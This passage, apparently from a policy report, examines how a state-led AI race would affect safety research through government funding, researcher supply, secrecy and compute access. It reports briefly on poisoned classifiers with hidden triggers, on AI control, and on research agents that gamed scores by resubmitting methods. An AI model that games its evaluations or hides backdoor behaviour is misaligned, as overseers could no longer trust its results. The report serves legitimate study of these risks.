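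DARPA had assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain. Some of the results suggested that explanation could also improve accuracy. For example, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used an explanation method to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right parts of a picture. Its accuracy at telling types of aircraft apart rose from 87.5% to 88.9%. The gain is small, but it is evidence against the theoretical models in which any increase in safety reduces performance.

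The program seems to have been cheap by defense standards. One team's four-year contract was worth close to $8 million, according to *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* (Daigle, 2017). If all twelve teams had received that much, the total would have been about $96 million, or $24 million a year, though the contracts probably varied. For comparison, DARPA asked for $409 million for AI research in fiscal year 2020, according to Inside Defense.

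DARPA also let outsiders use much of the work. Teams from universities and companies could publish, and a public website, XAITK, offers a toolkit from the program. In one project, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare developed a way to explain AI diagnoses of a collapsed lung, an injury common in civilian hospitals as well as on the battlefield. XAI shows that a security agency can pay for open research into how AI systems reach their decisions.

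XAI is weaker evidence that such an agency would pay for alignment research. It was meant for people deciding whether to trust a system's recommendation, and most of the systems were far simpler than today's frontier models. The work closest to current worries about deception was on poisoned classifiers, which behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in the input. In 2020, a person with an XAI tool could identify poisoned classifiers better than the automated systems of the time. But an attacker had planted those triggers, whereas alignment researchers also worry about unintended aims that a model picks up in training.

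#### Later programs

DARPA's later programs have focused more on assurance, meaning evidence that a system will behave as required. The Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception program developed defenses against inputs designed to fool a model, and its researchers released their testing tools. AI Quantified is looking for mathematical guarantees about what a model can do. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is building a team to attack military AI systems to find their weaknesses.

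In the Moment, which DARPA started in 2022, comes closest to alignment by name. It deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer, such as which wounded soldier to treat first. Turek outlined a plan in 2021 for researchers to give an AI system and trusted human decision-makers the same scenarios, then score how closely their choices matched. This measures whether a system decides as a chosen group of people would, but not whether it would continue to do so if it became much more capable or detected that it wasn't being tested.

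### What Washington has asked for

In July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that called on DARPA to lead a new program on interpretability, AI control and robustness. AI control means keeping a model from doing harm even if its aims are wrong. DARPA's partners would be the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The AI Action Plan argues that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defense. So the government officially regards interpretability as useful for security, but the plan set no budget for the program.

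The orders that President Trump signed in June 2026 deal more with what agencies should buy than with what researchers should study. National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 calls for steerable and controllable systems, which could create demand for alignment work because companies would have to meet that standard to sell to the government. But a company could meet it by testing its current product more thoroughly, without learning anything that applies to later systems. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the memorandum's joint research concerns the security of data centers and AI technologies.

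Executive Order 14409, signed the same week, had a similar emphasis. It directed officials to identify grant money for research on using AI to find software vulnerabilities. The order relied on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service noted that this left the funding for several of its tasks unclear.

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom has paid for alignment research more directly. The government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Its partners included Canada's government, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The project offered outside researchers computing power and grants of up to £1 million, and invited people from fields such as complexity theory and economics. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI among the new contributors,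 and the institute had chosen about 60 projects in eight countries.

A body with "Security" in its name can therefore fund open alignment research if its government tells it to. But Britain has less to lose by sharing than the United States or China, because neither regards it as its main rival. The grants are therefore better evidence of what a supporting ally might fund than of what a leading contender would.

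### How much money there is

There is no reliable total for spending on safety research, because funders define it differently and the companies that probably spend the most don't report it separately. A narrow definition covers technical work on alignment, interpretability and control. A broad one adds AI security, misuse and policy, which can easily make the total several times as large. The published amounts below mostly fit the narrow definition, although XAI and the NSF program also cover work on less advanced systems.

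| Funder | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, XAI (2017–2021) | About $96 million, if all contracts matched the known one | Explaining AI decisions to users |
| NSF and philanthropic partners (announced 2023) | $20 million | Safe learning systems, mainly at universities |
| Open Philanthropy (2025) | About $40 million planned for one call for proposals | Technical safety research |
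| UK Alignment Project (by early 2026) | £27 million | Alignment and control research |

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long been the largest philanthropic funder in the field. The table leaves out its other grants and many smaller funders. It also mixes money spent with money promised, so the amounts show the scale of funding but not an annual total.

The government programs in the table total less than $200 million over nearly a decade. A single company that spent $10 billion a year on research and 2% of it on safety would match that in one year. At 5%, it would spend $500 million a year on safety. Small changes in companies' priorities could therefore matter more than all the government funding in the table.

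Those priorities change. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible within a year. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from explaining neural networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while methods that translate a model's internal activity into text were working better. Anthropic already uses such methods for some of its monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

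Anthropic's change may well be sensible, and nothing suggests that a government caused it. But it shows that military buyers are not the only ones with short time horizons. One argument against a state-led race is that public money would pull interpretability away from long-term private research. Anthropic's change weakens that argument, because some of that research is moving to shorter time horizons anyway.

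### Defense and civilian research budgets

Decisions about the whole US research budget also affect safety research, because universities depend heavily on civilian agencies. President Trump's request for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, would have moved a lot of money from civilian to defense research. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) reports that Congress mostly refused to cut the civilian agencies.

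| Agency | Change requested | Change enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | +23% | +3% |
| National Institutes of Health | −41% | +1% |
| Energy Department | −16% | −0.4% |
| NASA | −34% | −2% |
| National Science Foundation | −55% | −3% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, especially for defense. The requested increase depended on $37.1 billion from a separate spending law, and without that money defense research would have fallen by 18%. The enacted figures cover only regular appropriations. Agencies also may not spend all the money in an approved budget. The Congressional Research Service pointed to reports of terminated grants, frozen funds and staff cuts at research agencies.

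In April 2026, the president tried again with his budget request for fiscal year 2027. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reported that the request would raise total defense spending by 42% and cut nondefense research by 10%. The NSF's budget would fall 55%, from $8.8 billion to $4 billion, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, would lose $993 million. The AI Action Plan had chosen the NSF and CAISI as partners for DARPA's interpretability program. AI fared better than most subjects, with $1.2 billion for supercomputers at two national laboratories, so the cuts might have spared some AI safety work.

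The budget requests are fairly good evidence of how a president who sees AI as a race would want to spend research money, but the enacted 2026 budget suggests that Congress may not approve those plans. A state-led race doesn't have to reduce civilian research, though in the United States avoiding cuts has depended on Congress.

### What a security buyer favors

A security agency has the most reason to pay for safety work when a failure would soon hurt the agency itself, in a system it already owns. Reliability, robustness against attack and protection from theft meet these conditions, and agencies can write them into a contract and test whether the contractor has delivered. An agency also has reason to fund interpretability when it helps an operator decide whether to trust a system, as in XAI, or helps the agency find a hidden backdoor in a model it has bought.

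A state in an AI race has weak reasons to fund safety research on systems much more capable than today's, because the benefits are uncertain and may come too late for the officials who pay for it. DARPA is a partial exception, since it exists to fund research that may fail, and it paid for XAI when explaining neural networks had little immediate military use. But its program managers still have to name a military problem that the research would solve, and it's hard to write a military requirement for a system that nobody knows how to build.

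A security buyer also has little reason to make safety methods work on other developers' models. Tests that outsiders can run, or tools that suit many kinds of system, cost extra and mostly help developers who aren't paying for them. The buyer likewise has little reason to fund research that could give it grounds to stop. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a closely pursued leader builds its system despite knowing it is dangerous, so better evidence of the danger would be worth little to it.

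The most awkward gap is in research on limiting what operators can make an AI do. Katzke and Futerman point out that people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and that a very powerful AI would likewise need principles that override its operators' instructions. An agency that asks for a steerable system wants nearly the opposite. Armed forces have legal duties, so they might pay for a system that refuses plainly unlawful commands, but they are much less likely to pay for one that could resist its own government's attempt to seize power.

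If security agencies don't fund this work and companies focus on the next 18 months, it will depend largely on philanthropists, civilian science agencies and programs like Britain's. The published grants from these sources are tens of millions of dollars each, a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model.

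## Competition for researchers and computing power

In its early years, a state-led AI race would probably take experienced safety researchers out of open work faster than new ones could replace them. A government can double a budget in a year, but it takes much longer to train a good researcher or build a chip factory. AI agents that do research may ease the shortage of researchers, though they make computing power and access to models matter more.

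### When new money mostly raises pay

Most research spending goes to researchers' pay. When a government hires scarce researchers away from other employers, it raises researchers' pay and total spending but hardly changes the amount of research.

Using pay data from the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey, Goolsbee (1998) found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that federal research spending significantly raised the pay of US scientists and engineers. The effect was strongest for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others whose work was close to defense. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers got no such raise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, so a general rise in engineers' pay is unlikely to explain the result.

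Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effect of research funding may be 30% to 50% too high, because they count researchers' raises as additional research. If so, a program that seemed to produce $100 million of extra research produced about $67 million to $77 million. He also argued that the raises hurt firms without federal contracts. If the Pentagon bids up the pay of electrical engineers, a computer maker gets less research from the same budget. If the computer maker raises its budget to keep its engineers, a study of private research spending will count the increase as crowding in.

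Some evidence weighs against this reading of the crowding-in results. Moretti and colleagues also looked at pay and employment, and they attribute the growth in private research spending to "actual increases in R&D employment, not just higher labor costs," according to an abstract of their study quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*. But the industries that grew may have hired from industries that received no funding, so both findings could be right. Higher pay also attracts people into a field, so a raise that buys little research in one year may buy more later.

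### What a doubled budget buys

The effect depends on the supply elasticity, *e*, which is the percentage increase in the number of researchers that follows a 1% increase in pay. Total spending on researchers is pay times headcount. If pay is multiplied by *p*, headcount is multiplied by *p*^*e* and spending by *p*^(1+*e*). Setting the last of these equal to 2 gives the effect of doubling the budget:

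*headcount is multiplied by 2^(e/(1+e))*

The last column of the table assumes that a government supplies all the new money and that the original funders, who employed 100 people, keep their budget fixed.

| Supply elasticity | Pay multiplied by | Headcount multiplied by | People the original funders can still afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.78 | 1.12 | 56 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 71 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.68 | 84 |

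With an elasticity of 0.2, the government ends up with 56 researchers, but 44 of them used to work for the original funders and only 12 are new to the field. With an elasticity of 3, it ends up with 84, of whom 68 are new. How much this hurts outsiders depends on what the 44 do next. If they move from universities to a classified safety program, the amount of safety research stays the same, but outsiders can use less of it. If the government has them make models more capable instead, their safety research stops.

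The elasticity of the supply of AI safety researchers is unknown, but it must rise with time. In the first few months, a new employer can hire only people already in the field. Within a year or two, machine learning engineers and physicists can switch fields, and after five years or more, universities can train new researchers. A sudden race would therefore displace much more existing safety research at the start than later.

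That later growth isn't automatic. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, criticized US policy for increasing the demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would train more of them. Defense funding has sometimes increased both the demand for researchers and the number trained. After Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which authorized 5,500 graduate fellowships over four years, though not only in science. Pentagon money also supported the university laboratories where many early computer scientists trained. Goolsbee's estimates are a better guide to a short race than to one that lasts long enough for newly funded students to graduate.

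### How quickly a state can hire

According to Kantor and Whalley, NASA's contractor workforce grew from 30,500 people in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while its own staff grew from 10,200 to 34,300. Universities accounted for only 1.7% of the 1965 total, so most of this workforce was not in a position to train students.

Twelvefold growth in five years is weak evidence that the supply of workers was very elastic. The figures include every kind of worker, and they count the people working for one customer, not everyone in the country who could do the work. A single customer's workforce can grow very fast by drawing people away from work for other customers. Many aerospace workers could move from aircraft or missiles to spacecraft, and inventors moved toward the places that had space work.

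A state AI project with 1% of the workforce of NASA's contractors would have several times as many jobs as there are technical AI safety researchers in the world.

### How many safety researchers there are

The most detailed recent count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), lists about 600 full-time-equivalent staff working on technical AI safety at 67 active organizations. The number had been growing by about 21% a year. The largest employer is Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, a total of only 90. The rest work mostly at nonprofits, universities and small companies.

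The organizations it lists under interpretability have about 120 people. That number is only a rough guide to the branch's size, because the list puts all of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability and all of Google DeepMind's, including an interpretability team, under another heading. The list has no separate total for alignment.

The real total is probably higher. The author estimated each organization's numbers from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and agreed that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind might be too low. One commenter noted that every past revision had raised the count, and suggested that the real number might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people in 2025. The count also leaves out staff at AI companies who work on safety only part of the time.

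A state project that hired 200 safety researchers would take a third of the field on the low count and a sixth on the high one. The loss would be worse than those fractions suggest if the project hired mostly senior people, who train new researchers. MATS, one of the main training programs, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. About 600 applicants for its empirical research tracks reached the third stage of selection for the summer 2026 cohort. Because MATS has nearly one mentor for each fellow, it would have to shrink if a state project hired half of its mentors, however many people applied. Hiring senior researchers in the first year of a race could therefore reduce the supply of new safety researchers for years afterward.

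### Who could work on a secret project

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that in 2023 about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. GovAI's *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, an older survey report, says that half of the US AI workforce was born abroad. Neither figure shows how many are foreign nationals, since many immigrants become citizens. AI companies don't publish numbers, and the count of safety researchers doesn't record nationality. But non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields, according to Lawfare, so foreign nationals probably make up a large share of researchers, particularly younger ones.

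The United States generally reserves security clearances for citizens, so classifying a safety project would exclude many foreign researchers regardless of their backgrounds. Even cleared researchers might find the work unattractive, because the most secure government facilities ban phones and give few people access to more than one laboratory's work. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a national AI project would probably need stricter security than most of these facilities have.

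Export controls can exclude foreign nationals from unclassified research. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30, but it could impose similar ones on later models.

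Chinese nationals would have the most trouble. Just Security notes that license exceptions allow companies to share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries, but that no comparable exception covers China. A company has to apply for a separate license for each Chinese national and keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to build a national project, claims that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and treats this as an insider threat. In January 2026, a group of senators urged a ban on Chinese citizens at the US national laboratories, where the government had approved access for as many as 3,200 of them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Most of those people probably don't work on AI, but the Energy Department's AI program, the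 Genesis Mission, is based at the laboratories.

These exclusions would make a secret project worse at safety research but might leave more of it in the open. Suppose that half of 600 researchers could not get a clearance. A project that hired 200 would take two-thirds of those who could, while the 300 without clearances would stay in open research if they stayed in the country. Visa rules have a similar effect. The Institute for Progress points out that they favor universities, so many foreign researchers remain in academia. But immigration problems also drive researchers out of the country. In an older CSET survey, 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates who worked in the United States reported difficulties with the immigration system, compared with 12% of non-citizens in other countries. Researchers who leave can still publish safety work, though they may have a harder time accessing American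 models.

### Whether a state could match company pay

AI companies already draw safety researchers away from universities and nonprofits, so some of that loss would happen even without a race. US civil service salaries are mostly capped at around $200,000 a year, and frontier companies often pay several times that, including shares. Government agencies already struggle to hire. In July 2026, Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* described an "urgent shortage" of government staff who understand AI security.

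A government committed to a large project could get around the pay scale by hiring through contractors, as NASA did. A thousand researchers at $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, or about 2% of NASA's peak budget of $51 billion in 2021 dollars. The state could also offer access to models that no outsider can study. That access or the national cause would attract some researchers, but others would refuse work they couldn't publish.

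Universities and nonprofits could not match such pay, because much of their money comes in fixed grants and philanthropic and civilian funding for safety research is already small. They would face more competition for researchers even if the state hired only from companies, since the companies would then need replacements. But company researchers often can't publish everything they find, so outsiders would lose access to less research if one of them moved to a state project than if a university professor did.

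### Computing power and access to models

Safety researchers also need access to models. For some work, querying a company's model over the internet is enough. Interpretability researchers usually need the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the computing power to run it. Outsiders can study open-weight models this way because anyone can download them, but most of the strongest American models are closed.

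Companies do give some outside researchers access to their models. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, access to GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before its release in November 2026. This included a version without biological safeguards, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's tests of the same model with its cyber safeguards off. Such access helps testers find dangerous behavior but doesn't by itself let them study the model's internals. It also depends on permission that a government could withdraw. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that the US administration had not published its framework for frontier models, and that it was unclear whether companies could still share models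 with other governments.

Public programs help researchers with the cost of computing. The National Science Foundation's National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in 2024, gives American academics computing time from agencies and companies. Britain has Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 AI chips. Such programs provide enough computing power for a lot of work on small and medium-sized models, but the largest private data centers have hundreds of thousands of chips.

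In a race, the government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to fill national defense orders before others. President Kennedy gave the Apollo program the highest national priority in 1962. The act covers services as well as goods, so it could probably apply to rented computing power. A university group could then have to wait longer for computing power even though nobody had decided to cut safety research.

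The supply formula also applies to chips. Chip factories take years to build, so a sudden rise in government demand would mostly raise prices at first. A safety group with a fixed budget would then get less computing power. A government could avoid this by reserving part of its capacity for outside safety researchers, which would cost it little compared with training a frontier model.

### Can AI agents replace scarce researchers?

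AI agents might ease the shortage of researchers, because a company can start more copies of a model much faster than a university can train a scientist. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten problems that researchers already know how to measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open-weight model to behave better, and tried them. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours. A method did not qualify if it made the model significantly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

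The agents' top method improved the model on all ten problems, including on a test they had not seen. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose ideas. On all seven problems the researchers chose, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

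The comparison gave the agents an advantage because they could try an idea, see the score and try again, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck probably raised it somewhat. Even so, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so an agent that needed ten times as many hours would still be much cheaper.

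Cheap agents are less useful when nobody can score the results. An agent can't use trial and error to fix a failure that nobody has noticed, or one that will appear only in much more capable systems. People also have to watch for cheating. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

Models are also weak at deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers and 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

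These results are somewhat uncertain. With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points, so it is hard to tell which models have better judgment. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that the models had not had enough time or resources either. However, a larger test of machine learning research in general had a similar result. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had models judge 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, and found that the models were persistently too optimistic.

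Poor research judgment wastes computing power, which is why *TastyBench* describes good research judgment as a "compute efficiency multiplier." The waste hardly mattered in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, because each attempt trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and all 1,601 attempts needed only about 800 chip-hours of training. But some failures may appear only when an AI system has worked on its own for days. Picking the right idea would matter much more if testing one idea took 1,000 chips for a week, because a single attempt would then use 168,000 chip-hours, or about 210 times as much as all the training in the experiment.

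So agents probably make the supply of labor much more elastic for safety problems with a clear score, but have much less effect on the rest. Where they work well, computing power and models become the limit. A government could restrict the agents, as one briefly did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 available, according to Greenberg Traurig. Outside researchers also need models for the agents to work on. The two largest open-weight models that Chen and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-32B, came from Chinese companies, so part of this American research depended on companies in a rival country releasing their models.

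Some safety research can't be done with open-weight models. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model than Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the unfinished model's score on an automated alignment test to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. An outside group could have paid to use Sonnet 5, but only Anthropic could supply the unfinished model.

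## What secrecy did to later research in the twentieth century

In the best-studied cases of the twentieth century, secrecy usually reduced the research that built on a hidden result, and it pushed some firms out of the affected fields. The harm seems to have been smaller when a government released results after a few years, but even a delay could set back scientists who depended on the newest discoveries.

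### How secrecy reduces spillovers

People can't build on a result they have never seen, and they may spend years finding it again. Suppose a classified laboratory learns that a promising way of monitoring AI models doesn't work. If five outside groups then each spend a year on the same method, one published page could have saved them that work. Failures are especially easy to repeat because outsiders may eventually learn of a successful method from a product that uses it, but they won't learn of a failed one that way.

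Mistakes also last longer when fewer people can look for them, as with the classified records of nuclear weapon accidents. The same problem could arise with classified tests of AI models.

Secrecy can reduce the amount of research as well as access to it. A firm earns little from an invention it is not allowed to sell, patent or discuss, so it has reason to work on something else.

### Secret patents in World War II

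The US Patent Office unintentionally created a good test of these effects. From July 1940, it could order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defense. Inventors could not appeal, and those who disobeyed risked losing their patent rights and, from 1941, up to two years in prison. Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the effects of these orders. The office issued more than 11,000 during the war, about one for every 25 patent applications. The details below come from the accepted manuscript, Gross (2022).

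The secrecy orders covered much more than weapons. Between 1939 and 1945, among applications that later became patents, they applied to 45% of those in cryptography (the design of codes and ciphers), 38% in radar and 29% in synthetic resins and rubber. Any one of four agencies could have an application made secret, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office lifted an order early. One official wrote in 1945 that reviewers naturally tended to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. On November 30, 1945, the office lifted nearly all of them at once. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

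#### Which firms moved away

For each firm and field, Gross measured the share of wartime patent applications that the Patent Office ordered secret. He then tested whether that share was related to whether the firm still patented in the field after the war, controlling for its patenting before the war. Every firm in the main comparison had patented in the field before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order there, so he was comparing firms that worked in similar areas.

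The table gives the estimated drop, in percentage points, in a firm's chance of patenting in the field if all of its wartime applications there were secret rather than almost none.

| Firms | 1946–1950 | 1951–1955 | 1956–1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 30 | 25 |
| Without an OSRD contract | 40 | 38 | 26 |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | 67 | 65 | 40 |
| With an OSRD contract | None detected | None detected | None detected |

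Contractors of OSRD, the wartime research office, already had a customer for secret work and could get permission to discuss a secret invention with military suppliers. Firms without a government customer had much less reason to stay in these fields. The figures for small firms may be somewhat too high, because their patenting in these fields may have been falling before the war, though that decline isn't statistically significant.

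Patent data can't show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they did less research, because small firms reacted most, even though large firms usually find it easier to switch to trade secrets. The orders ended in 1945, but firms were still avoiding the affected fields 15 years later. Gross suggests that changing a research program is expensive, so firms that had moved to another field had little reason to move back. Congress also extended secrecy orders into peacetime in the early 1950s, which may have kept some firms away.

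#### What happened to the inventions

Reviewers chose important inventions to keep secret, so secret patents received more citations from later patents than ordinary ones did. A simple comparison would therefore make secrecy look helpful. Gross avoided this problem by using the mass release, which meant that an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from mid-1945 stayed secret for a few months. He compared secret patents with others from the same field and year, then checked whether the secret ones did relatively better when they had been secret for less time.

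After this adjustment, among inventors without OSRD contracts, a secret patent from 1945 was 13 percentage points more likely than one from 1940 to receive any citation. About 86% of patents in this group received at least one, so the relative difference is 15%. Patents held by OSRD contractors showed no such pattern.

The gap was mainly in inventions that followed within three or four years, and it then faded. Gross interprets this as a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions, not as permanently lost knowledge. Longer secrecy had no detectable effect on whether a patent became highly cited, which may mean inventors eventually took up the most useful ideas anyway.

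Citations are an imperfect measure. Patent examiners added most of them, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related but not that one inventor had learned from the other. The Patent Office also didn't print citations until 1947. Gross therefore repeated the test with new words from wartime patent titles, checking how often they appeared in later titles. The pattern was similar, although fewer than 100 of those words came from secret patents.

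Secrecy also kept products off the market for a while. Gross searched the catalogs of Du Pont, then the largest US chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalog, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogs. By 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups.

The policy seems to have kept the inventions secret, as the government wanted. Before 1945, new words from secret patents were no more common in books or other patents than new words from ordinary patents. Use of the words from secret patents then jumped. This is fairly good evidence that the public didn't see the inventions while they were secret, but it can't rule out that enemy spies did.

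Nobody knows how much secrecy harmed American invention overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which fits the boom Gross and Sampat found around OSRD research. Secrecy did little measurable harm to firms that also received government contracts and could share some of their results. Most of the harm fell on firms outside this group. In an AI race, the outsiders could include universities and nonprofits working on safety.

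### Scientists cut off by World War I

Secrecy orders affected one invention at a time, whereas World War I interrupted scientific exchange across entire fields. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the effects on scientists on both sides. A leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication before the war and about 500 days after publication in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. Allied scientists then boycotted colleagues from Germany and its wartime allies until 1926.

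Scientists on each side largely stopped citing the other's new work. The share of their references that went to recent enemy research fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share for research from home, a drop of about 85%. This was probably because they didn't know about the new work rather than because of hostility, since they kept citing enemy research from before the war.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by following 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had relied on top research from the other side with fields that had relied on top research from home. For example, 32% of American biochemists' prewar citations to top research were to work from the other side, mostly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year relative to biologists.

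Losing access to the best work did the most damage. The decline was more than twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%. In a field like American biochemistry, a scientist's chance of publishing work worthy of a Nobel nomination in a given year had been about one in 1,000, and the estimated drop nearly eliminated it. The more productive half of scientists also lost much more output than the less productive half.

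War disrupts science in other ways, such as by drafting students. Iaria and colleagues still found a drop in publications when they accounted for war deaths and for fighting on a country's territory, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas. They found a similar drop when they looked only at American scientists, although no battles took place in the United States. But they couldn't separate the effect of losing journals from the effect of losing meetings and personal contact.

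These results make delay look worse than the patent evidence does. Most of the papers were delayed rather than kept secret, yet by 1930 the scientists who had depended on the other side still hadn't caught up. One reason may be that the interruption covered whole fields and lasted about 12 years.

A split between American and Chinese AI researchers would resemble the 1914 case more than a set of secrecy orders. Papers now cross borders instantly, so a government or company would have to withhold them deliberately to have a similar effect. But the most advanced work mattered most in 1914, so withholding only a few of the best safety results could still do a lot of harm.

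### How cryptographers made the same discovery twice

Cryptography is the clearest case of a secret discovery that outsiders had to make again. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The receiver publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second, private key that decrypts it.

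The best-known method relies on the fact that it is easy to multiply two prime numbers but hard to recover them from a very large product. Here is a toy version with the primes 3 and 11. The public key is their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The receiver raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, and again keeps the remainder:

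*31⁷ = 27,512,614,111, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33*

Anyone who knows the two primes can calculate the private exponent. That is trivial for 33 but impractical if the primes are large enough.

James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in a secret 1970 paper that encryption of this kind was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the method above in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterward. GCHQ saw little practical use for the idea with the computers of the time. In 1976, Williamson wrote that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he couldn't prove that the method was secure. The agency didn't disclose the work until 1997.

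Academics in the United States made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and Ralph Merkle had been working on a similar idea. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found the method based on primes that Cocks had found about four years earlier. Diffie and Hellman also described digital signatures, which let a receiver check who sent a message. The early GCHQ papers that Britain later released don't seem to include that idea.

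#### Attempts to restrict publication

In July 1977, an NSA employee warned the engineering society IEEE that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting might violate arms export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own. MIT stopped mailing copies of the new method for several months while it sought legal advice. Hellman presented two students' work himself because a university lawyer thought Stanford could defend a professor more easily than a student.

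The next year, the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors. It withdrew both orders within months, after protests. In 1980, Adleman learned that the NSA wanted to pay for part of a project he had asked the National Science Foundation to fund. He refused, fearing that the agency would control what he could publish.

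The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981, a group of academics and officials recommended a voluntary review, in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publication but could refuse any changes it requested. Davida dissented. The NSA rarely objected to a paper, so the review seems to have delayed little research. The review also couldn't guarantee secrecy. In 1989, Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by Merkle after the NSA objected, but an outside reader had already passed on a copy, and the programmer John Gilmore posted it online.

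#### What open work produced

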